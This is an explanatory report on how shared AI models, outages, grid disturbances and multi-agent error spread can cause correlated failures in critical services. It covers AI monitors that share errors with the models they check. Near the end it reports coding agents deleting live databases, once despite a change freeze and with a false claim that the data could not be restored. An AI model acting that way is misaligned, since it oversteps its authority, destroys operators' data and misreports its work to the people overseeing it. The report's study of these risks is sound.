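Benchmark agreement is a poor guide to how often services will fail together in practice. The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so if both are wrong on 8% of questions, they give the same wrong answer on about 5%. Benchmarks also can't show whether errors would happen on the same day. They leave out the instructions and data that each operator adds, the staff who might catch a mistake, and the services that depend on the answer. The studies are good evidence against treating different models as independent, but they can't provide a value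 for b.

### Herding in finance

Authorities have studied shared models most closely in finance. If many funds use similar models, the same news may lead them all to sell the same shares, which is a common-mode event. The price falls, and a cascade follows as investors who bought with borrowed money have to sell to repay their loans, which lowers the price further. Similar trading programs contributed to the sudden fall in share prices in the flash crash of 2010, long before today's models existed.

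In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned of two possible dangers. Shared weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and so misprice credit, and more advanced AI trading strategies could make firms' behaviour increasingly correlated.

Surveys show that the more worrying uses are still uncommon. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly" (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator.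 Some 80% of firms that answered the full survey used AI agents to support human-controlled decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. One of its members, Jonathan Hall, warned that trading agents could collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

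Regulators might not recognise AI herding if it began. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on a survey with 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few respondents collected data on market correlations linked to AI. The report also found that firms apparently made little use of generative AI in critical functions.

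With so little to observe, researchers have turned to simulations. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and measured how similar the rest was. If σ² is the variance of that remainder for one trader and ρ is the average correlation between traders, the variance of the average over N traders is

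(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same, much like the common-cause term in the beta-factor formula. In the experiment, the variance for a single model was 0.021, and adding more models could not bring the variance of the average below about 0.010. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so this is weak evidence that providers don't matter.

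Ross and colleagues then let models trade in a simulated market with a single asset. When the models had good information, their similarity helped keep prices closer to the true value than in a market of random traders. In another test, every model received commentary claiming that the asset's estimated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders. The most capable of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

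Every trader read the same false commentary, so the test is as much evidence about a shared source of information as about shared models. Each simulated market also contained only one family of models, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture would have done better. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are also running simulations in which AI agents act as portfolio managers.

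### The case for sharing a model

A shared model may still be the safer choice if it fails less often. A provider with thousands of customers can afford more testing than a hospital with its own system, and it hears about faults from all of them. It can then fix each fault for everyone at once.

The beta-factor formula shows how reliable a shared model must be to match the joint-failure risk of separate systems. If three separate systems each fail with probability 0.01 and b = 0.1, all three fail together with a probability of about 0.001. A single shared model with a failure probability of 0.001 carries the same risk of joint failure and causes only a tenth as many failures overall. In general, the risks are equal when the shared model's failure probability is about b times that of each separate system. The more alike the separate models are, the smaller the improvement needed. If they already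 have half their failures in common, the shared model needs to be only twice as reliable.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a related case, mainly about hiring. They argue that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes trace to one ranking. They also argue that human recruiters would not be independent judges, because they share biases too. In their simulations with 1,000 job candidates, an algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did best. Separate estimates came close behind, and a single ordinary estimate shared by all the firms did worse than either. Raghavan, who helped start the monoculture debate, now agrees with Hedden that critics have overstated the problem, although both accept that one algorithm may explore too little and that pooling estimates may be impractical.

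Their argument applies only partly to critical services. Averaging many models would reduce everyday errors, but a faulty update to the pooled system would still reach everyone who used it. Timing also matters more for hospitals than for hiring, because three emergency departments can cover for one another only if they fail on different days. A region could reasonably accept somewhat more failures in total to avoid having them all at once.

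### Mixed suppliers, staged updates and simpler backups

Using a mix of suppliers protects best against a fault at one company, such as a bad update or an outage. If half the hospitals in a region use a different provider's model, they can keep working and take some of the other hospitals' patients. A mix protects less well against errors that different models share. On the Hugging Face questions, the estimates by Kim and colleagues imply that two typical models from the same company and with the same design gave the same wrong answer about 54% of the time when both were wrong. For two models that differed in both company and design, the figure was about 40%, still far above the 13% expected from guessing.

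In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) draws on that result to argue against letting similar models write, defend and test the same software, since the others are likely to miss a weakness that one overlooks.

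Staged updates limit how many organisations receive a fault before someone notices it. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the Falcon program, but files like the one that caused the crashes went to everyone at once. Releasing the file first to 1% of the machines that crashed would have affected about 85,000 computers and spared the rest. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files as well.

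Subtle faults are harder to catch through a staged release. If a new model mishandles one case in a thousand, staff must check about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake, and they must recognise it as a mistake. OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small number of users before the full release. They seemed to like it, and the company gave that more weight than the doubts of some expert testers. Operators can protect themselves by staying on an older version until they have tested the new one on their own cases, for as long as the provider keeps the old one running. A staged release does not help with a flaw already in the version everyone uses.

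A backup that does not use general-purpose AI avoids the common cause of failure. It might be a fixed set of rules, an older program or trained staff with paper forms. If all three systems in the earlier example fail together one time in 1,000, and an unrelated backup fails one time in 20 when needed, the chance of all four failing drops to one in 20,000. A fourth AI model with the same weakness as the others could not reduce the risk as much.

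Manual backup may not have enough capacity to replace the model. A dispatch centre that handles 1,000 requests a day with AI may manage only 300 by hand, so it has to decide beforehand which requests to prioritise. Staff also lose skills they don't use, and an organisation that has cut the jobs can't bring people back within an hour. Regular drills with the model switched off would show how much work the backup can handle.

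## When an AI service stops

A general-purpose model can also disrupt an organisation by becoming unavailable. Staff notice this sooner than a wrong answer, because they get an error message or no response. They then have to do the work another way until the service returns.

### Backlogs, rivals and restarts

Suppose a hospital group receives 40 referral letters an hour and uses a model to sort them. Staff can process 50 an hour with the model but only 15 by hand. If the model stops for three hours, 25 letters an hour pile up, and 75 are waiting when it returns. Staff can then process only ten more letters an hour than arrive, so the backlog takes another seven and a half hours to clear.

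In general, let n be the number of letters that arrive each hour, h the number staff can process by hand, c the number they can process with the model, and T the length of the outage in hours. Then

backlog = T(n − h)

time to clear it = T(n − h) / (c − n)

For a three-hour outage with 40 letters an hour, the results are:

| By hand, per hour | With the model, per hour | Backlog | Time to clear |
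|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 75 | 7.5 hours |
| 15 | 44 | 75 | about 19 hours |
| 30 | 50 | 30 | 3 hours |
| 40 | 50 | none | none |

An organisation that normally runs close to its limit recovers slowly even from a short outage. Whether the delay causes harm depends on how long the work can wait. In the first row, if staff take letters in order of arrival, none waits more than two hours. A two-hour wait is fine for a routine referral but not for a suspected stroke. Staff could deal with urgent letters first, but someone would have to identify them without the model.

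Many users will switch to a rival service rather than wait for theirs to return. Suppose three AI companies of equal size each run at 75% of capacity. If one stops, the other two have room for only two thirds of its work. Unlike a power line, an AI service can refuse requests it can't handle and keep serving everyone else. But programs often try again after a refusal, and if each one immediately makes three more attempts, the number of requests can quadruple. Requests can also surge when a service restarts, as postponed work and repeated attempts arrive together. Engineers usually limit these surges by making programs wait longer after each failed attempt, with some randomness in the delay, and by letting users back in gradually.

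Parts of this sequence have already happened. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*, Anthropic's chatbot went down for part of a morning during a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT. In another incident, OpenAI changed its traffic routing and accidentally overloaded a small part of its capacity, and affected users could not load ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. During more than two hours of errors and delays on 2 June 2026, OpenAI also wrongly rejected requests to its coding agent, Codex, with a "too many requests" error code (OpenAI, 2026).

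### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were all disrupted on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. The times below are in US Pacific Time and come from company status pages and statements in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

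| Service | Trouble began | Company reported a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 |
| Grok | about 6:30 | 10:05 |
| ChatGPT | about 7:43 | 9:15 |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all affected at once for 93 minutes. Some users of Google's Gemini also had problems, though Google had not confirmed a widespread outage. The disruption also affected the connections that other companies' software uses to reach Claude, as well as coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI.

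SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that the company did not say what had gone wrong or which partners it meant. Anthropic is an obvious candidate. Epoch AI's data-centre directory entry *Colossus 1* (2026) describes a Memphis site where SpaceXAI owns the chips and Anthropic has contracted to use all of them. A shared cause for the Claude and Grok outages is likely but unconfirmed, since Anthropic attributed its outage only to infrastructure problems.

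ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. Some users suspected that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. The timing is consistent with that, but OpenAI has had routing faults at other times, and none of the companies has linked the incidents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day.

Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports a similar case in June 2024, when ChatGPT was unavailable for nearly three hours and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had shorter problems the same morning. Users who switched from ChatGPT may have overloaded the other two services, but this could again have been a coincidence.

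On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach. An organisation that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both. Cloudflare had distributed a configuration file that was too large for its own software. It restored most traffic in about three hours and finished the repair in just under six.

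The September outages are not known to have harmed any critical service. The automated assessment in OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, mentions thousands of affected users but no reported physical harm. News reports from that day and the next describe trouble for businesses and programmers. Such early reports could easily miss a delayed operation or a slow ambulance dispatch, because hospitals have little reason to tell technology journalists about either.

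### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

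The government allowed a limited release to trusted partners in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*; Mayer Brown). Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The interruption lasted 19 days.

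There was no technical failure, so extra servers or a second data centre would not have helped. In the terms that Rinaldi and colleagues used for infrastructure, this was a logical dependency, because users' access to the model depended on a legal decision. A hospital in Europe could have lost the model because of a dispute that involved neither the hospital nor its government.

Reserves that cover a three-hour outage would be of little use in a 19-day one. After 19 days, at the rates in the first row of the table, the hospital group would have 11,400 letters waiting and would need more than 47 days to clear them. In practice it would switch to another model long before the backlog grew that large. The order named only the Mythos and Fable models, so customers could use other Claude models or another company's. In September, several companies' services were unavailable at the same time, but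 only for a morning.

Switching models takes work, however. Instructions written for one model may produce different answers when given to another, and an operator in a critical sector should test the replacement on its own cases before relying on it. The June order gave customers no transition period for this testing. This interruption is not known to have harmed a critical service either.

### How far critical sectors depend on general-purpose AI

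The likely harm from an outage depends on what an operator uses the model for. Power companies have long used specialised AI to forecast demand and detect faults. If these programs run on the company's own computers, they will keep working when a chatbot provider has an outage. Office staff may use a general-purpose model to draft letters and summarise meetings, but the company can supply electricity without it. The danger is much greater if general-purpose AI is part of core operations, such as dispatching ambulances or deciding which power line to switch off.

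Accounts of AI in infrastructure often group older and newer kinds of AI together. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* mentions utilities that use AI to balance load and look for anomalies, and transport systems that use it to coordinate traffic. Older specialised systems can do all of these tasks. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes dashboards, real-time load management and, more recently, tools in which several AI agents help staff make decisions.

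Broad surveys of AI use don't separate general-purpose models in critical roles from other AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. A shop with an AI marketing tool counts the same as a utility with AI in its control room. In a US government survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to patient records in 2024. Most of these systems estimate a particular risk, such as whether a patient will return to hospital, and are not general-purpose models.

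In finance, most firms that fully answered the UK survey of October 2026 used AI agents, but the Bank of England considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, describes a deeper dependence. It says that critical sectors "increasingly rely on AI for their core operations" and that AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. But the paper uses "AI" broadly, so it doesn't establish that those sectors depend on general-purpose models. The surveys don't establish this either, because they count users of AI rather than services that would stop without it.

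### The loop between AI and power

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI and critical sectors depend on each other. AI needs electricity for its chips, often water for cooling, and telecommunications to carry requests and answers. The companies that supply these are using more AI. A power failure could therefore interrupt an AI service that the power company needs for its repairs.

The danger depends on how likely each of the two links is. Suppose a serious power fault interrupts an AI service one time in five, and an interruption of that service causes new trouble on the grid one time in ten. The original fault then causes new grid trouble through AI one time in 50. If both probabilities rose to one in two, it would do so one time in four. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a control room that can work without AI greatly weakens the loop, since it lowers the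 second probability. If that probability is zero, a fault cannot return to the grid through AI, however often power cuts interrupt the service.

Data centres can also disturb the grid while their computers keep running. When lightning or a broken part causes a fault on a power line, the voltage nearby dips for a fraction of a second until automatic switches isolate the line. Data centres protect their equipment by switching to batteries and then generators. If many of them do so together, the supply of power on the grid suddenly far exceeds demand, and frequency and voltage rise. This is a common-mode response because the data centres react to the same dip with similar protective settings.

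The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of data-centre demand disappeared in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024 after a fault on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic attempts to restore the line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Some backup systems counted the dips and, after three within a minute, kept their data centres on backup power until someone reconnected them to the grid by hand.

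A much larger event followed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. About 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power after another 230-kilovolt fault in the same utility's area, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton's (2026) presentation for PJM, the operator of the largest US electricity grid. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that the disturbance could be felt from Washington, D.C., to Chicago. The local utility, Dominion Energy, said it stabilised the situation within minutes.

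PJM described large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability, so the event did not become a cascade. It was still a warning, because rising voltage disconnected one power station after another in Spain in 2025. The lost demand in Virginia was almost twice the 2,010 MW of generation lost at the start of the Spanish blackout, although PJM's grid is much larger. The figures cover data centres in general, including ordinary cloud computing, and don't show how much of the demand came from AI.

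### New rules for data centres

NERC first gave grid companies advice in a September 2025 alert, but later found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for these computing loads. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that several events prompted the alert, including some in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load disappeared within seconds.

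NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), the text of the alert, lists seven actions for grid companies:

- Obtain detailed data on how each data centre responds to electrical faults, including the settings of its backup power.
- Study how much computing load an area can hold before voltage or frequency becomes unstable.
- Repeat safety studies when a data centre grows or changes its settings or its main use, for instance from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
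- Test new sites before they open, where possible with the voltage 10% above and 10% below normal.
- Change equipment and settings so that ordinary faults don't cause a loss of demand.
- Install recorders that capture what happens during a disturbance.
- Set up direct communication between control rooms and data centres.

Grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August 2026, but NERC could not penalise them for not taking the actions. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, directed it to propose mandatory standards. Patel (2026) reported this in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, days before the event in Virginia. The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*.

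In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Since the July event, PJM had been considering "ride-through" standards, which require data centres to stay connected through brief dips in voltage (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). These standards would reduce the danger to the grid but would not help a hospital whose AI provider had failed for some other reason.

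### The Carnegie resilience agenda

The slow response to the data-centre problem supports Pendleton and colleagues' main argument that safeguards are cheapest before a technology becomes embedded. They compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began adding to their systems in the 1990s, which have exposed those systems to cyberattacks ever since. They want governments and companies to manage the risks of AI in critical infrastructure now, using established methods for digital technology, while heavy investment can cover the cost. They fear that changing course later will be difficult and extremely expensive.

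The agenda builds on *Cloud Reassurance*, a January 2024 Carnegie paper about the risks of concentrating so much of daily life in a handful of cloud companies. AI adds to that concentration, and Pendleton and colleagues also expect it to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people who can step in when it fails. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, strengthening and stress-testing the systems AI runs on, so that if one component fails, the failure does not spread.

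Mapping would have helped with the September outages. A customer who knew that Claude used computers in Memphis owned by the company behind Grok would have hesitated to use either service as a backup for the other. Customers can't map this on their own, because AI companies rarely publish which data centre handles which requests.

### Whether staff can still do the work

A manual fallback needs people who still have the skill. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

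The drop within a few months was large, but the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of it. The AI was also a specialised image program, and skill loss from general-purpose models could be smaller or larger, depending on how much of the task staff hand over to them.

An experiment with airline pilots suggests that manual skills fade more slowly than the thinking skills needed to fly without automation. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. If the same holds for an AI-assisted control room, staff may remember how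 to operate the switches but struggle to decide which ones to use.

Written procedures don't always help either. In 2018 Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 safety reports involving computer downtime at a US health system. In 46% of them, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or there was none to follow. Only about 28% described staff carrying out procedures successfully. People tend to file safety reports when something goes wrong, so the true success rate was probably higher.

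Manual work can succeed when people and equipment are ready for it. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored service within hours. This was possible because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still had staff who could use them.

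Operators can test an AI fallback much as Casner's team tested the pilots, by taking the automation away. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model and checking that employees can finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for an engineer. If the fallback is manual, the drill should last long enough for staff to tire. Otherwise the drill will overstate h in the backlog formula, and every backlog estimate will be too low.

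## When AI agents act on live systems

An AI agent's mistake can take effect without a person acting on it, unlike a wrong answer from a model that only advises. The agent may wrongly change a setting, delete a file or place an order with a supplier, and other software then uses the result as if it were correct.

Suppose an agent in a hospital pharmacy misreads a stock list and records 400 doses of an antibiotic instead of 40. The ordering program cancels the week's delivery because the record shows plenty of stock. The scheduling program then books operations that need the drug. Both programs work correctly with the number they receive. Staff may notice only when the shelf is empty, and by then they have to correct the record, arrange an urgent delivery and postpone operations.

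### How errors add up

Agents often work through long sequences of steps, and a small error rate at each step can add up to a large one overall. If each of n steps goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then

P(all steps succeed) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the result is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one run in five contains an error. If a check after each step catches a share c of the errors, and someone corrects them, then

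P(all steps succeed) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

A check that catches nine errors in ten cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, and about 98% of 20-step runs then succeed. Longer tasks need much better checks:

| Steps | No check | Check catches half | Check catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

The formula overstates the risk of failure by treating every uncaught error as fatal, since many mistakes are harmless and agents sometimes notice their own. It also treats every step as equally likely to fail. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents' abilities as "spiky", because an agent that handles a hard task well may fail without warning at one that looks easy. If 19 steps never fail and the twentieth fails one time in five, the average success rate per step is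 still 99% and about 80% of runs succeed. A good check at the weak step would catch most of these failures, but the operator has to know which step it is.

### Why a model is a poor check on itself

A check catches nine errors in ten only if it rarely fails on the same cases as the agent. A second copy of the same model, reading the same documents, is likely to make many of the same mistakes. If the two have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

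P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two models that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, and the less accurate model catches nine in ten of the other's mistakes. If their errors overlap as much as possible, both accept the same false claim 5% of the time, and the less accurate model catches none of the other's mistakes.

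The team tested 15 models on five sets of true and false statements. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' text answers. With that correlation and the error rates in the example, both models would be wrong at the same time in about 2.1% of cases, and the checker would catch only 57% of the errors. At that detection rate, about 92% of the 20-step runs would succeed, rather than 98%.

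Using a checker from a different model family helped only modestly. In one set of measurements of the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading that activity. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so Gorbett and colleagues consider a checker's accuracy more important than its family. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found more shared mistakes among more capable models.

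The safest checks don't use a language model. In the pharmacy, a simple program could compare the recorded stock with deliveries and prescriptions. It would flag 400 doses even if every model had misread the list in the same way.

### Errors that pass between agents

Companies often divide a large job among several agents. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how false information can spread among them. Agents use one another's output as a starting point, repetition makes a claim more persuasive, and unverified claims go into shared memory, where other agents find them later.

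Information can also degrade without any single large mistake. For *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), researchers had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. They asked the model the same ten factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, so each rewrite preserved on average about 94% of what remained in the previous version. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a humorous style may itself lead to facts being left out, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

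In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in each of six widely used agent frameworks a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some setups where agents had the job of reviewing the work.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error that began with the central agent reached the whole system. When it began with a worker agent, the infection rate was only about 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. Later corrections also left more work to undo. A correction at step 2 came after one round of contaminated work, and one at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds.

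The spread follows a rule much like the one for power lines. Suppose n agents all read one another's messages. Let β be the chance that an agent with the error passes it to a given other agent in one round, and δ the chance that an agent drops the error in that round. A new error tends to grow if

β(n − 1) / δ > 1

This fraction serves as the propagation ratio. For agents that communicate this way, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, which gives a ratio of about 15 for just two agents. The agents almost never dropped the error once they had accepted it. However, the researchers had put the notice in the first agent's basic instructions, which models normally trust, so agents might be more likely to reject an ordinary mistake.

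A factual error in a source that every agent reads may do more damage than one that reaches a single agent. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested both cases with six ways of organising agents and three Qwen models. The agents had to answer questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Average accuracy fell by 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the same error, and by about 2–4 points when only one did.

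The largest model was the most accurate before the errors but still lost 21–33 points when every agent received them. Yu and colleagues developed a method for finding the agent where a fault began, which is often not the one with the most visible symptoms. When they disabled some agents' instructions, accuracy fell from 32% to 17%. Restoring one agent chosen by their method raised it to 31%.

Having a coordinating agent check the other agents' work can reduce the spread of errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Errors in the agents' working records multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and unchecked, but by 4.4 when a coordinating agent checked their results. These factors don't measure how often whole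 tasks failed. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every arrangement with several agents did 39–70% worse than a single agent, so dividing a switching procedure among agents might make it less reliable.

Errors can also decrease as agents pass work along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent revised the answers of those before it. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the revisions also removed some correct material.

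The difference probably comes from what the later agents could see and what they had reason to trust. In the chains that improved, each agent had the original question and could check earlier answers against it. In the test by Xie's team, the false notice looked like an official instruction. Agents are therefore likely to be better at removing a doubtful claim than at questioning a wrong entry in an official record. All of these experiments used test tasks, not live infrastructure.

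### The flash crash of 2010

Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages, by changing the conditions the others respond to. Hammond and colleagues expect networks to become larger, faster and more densely connected as AI takes over roles from people, because software is easy to copy and can act quickly through many channels. They warn of feedback loops, in which a system's output returns as its input, and cite the flash crash as their historical example.

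On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.

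A simplified calculation shows when such a loop can accelerate. If each contract the program sells leads to m trades in the next minute, including the first sale, the program then sells 0.09m more. Its own sales therefore make it sell faster whenever m exceeds about 11. Hammond and colleagues note that, according to later research, high-frequency programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances but did not cause it.

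At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped end the fall in futures prices by stopping trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

The halt did not cover individual shares, and many of those kept falling. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values shortly before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Regulators then introduced halts for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 of these halts made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares. A halt can break a feedback loop, but halting one part of a connected system can disrupt other parts.

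Critical services also can't always stop while people work out what happened. A market can pause trading for five seconds, but a power grid has to balance supply and demand continuously. An agent that controls equipment therefore needs a safe state to return to, such as the last approved settings, and a person or simpler program that can take over.

### A hypothetical grid assistant

In an August 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI assistant that helps staff at a power transmission company sort incidents, plan maintenance and make operating decisions. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes about the grid's layout and advice from equipment suppliers.

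1. Someone tampers with one of these sources, or with a model update, while the grid is under strain.
2. The assistant recommends a diagnosis or switching action that is unsafe but looks reasonable.
3. An operator with too many alarms and too little time accepts it, because it seems to follow procedure.
4. The action changes protection settings, assumptions about power supply or the order in which staff investigate faults, and this puts more stress on neighbouring systems.
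5. Other tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment and makes recovery harder.

The third step still needs a person, who could stop the sequence. That chance would disappear if the company let the assistant operate switches itself. The example begins with sabotage, but an out-of-date manual could have the same effect.

The review treats the spread of such a failure, the loss of control over it and the slow response to it as separate problems. A failure can spread through shared models, data and automated decisions even where the physical equipment is separate. Automatic protection can add to the disturbance if several systems react to one another. People may keep formal authority but lose control in practice because they trust the system too readily or can't follow decisions made at machine speed. Many organisations also lack plans for handling AI failures, staff who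 understand such failures, and a clear division of responsibility between supplier and operator.

Thapa and colleagues argue that operators should measure the full time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, not just how quickly they detect it. That time includes confirming the alarm, understanding it, getting approval, acting and checking that the action worked. In the Iberian blackout, the grid lost its last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco 24 seconds after the first disconnection in Granada, so a control room that took two minutes to approve a response would have acted too late.

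The review has much less evidence on cascades than on other risks. Of the 226 sources its team examined in detail, 157 covered new capabilities for attack and defence, but only 23 covered spread between systems. The team acknowledges that the evidence is sparse and that such cascades are hard to observe.

### Agents that have damaged live systems

The documented cases mostly involve software companies. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, had ordered a freeze on changes. He recovered the data despite a message from the agent that it could not be restored. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

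A similar deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, affected other businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups on 24 April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

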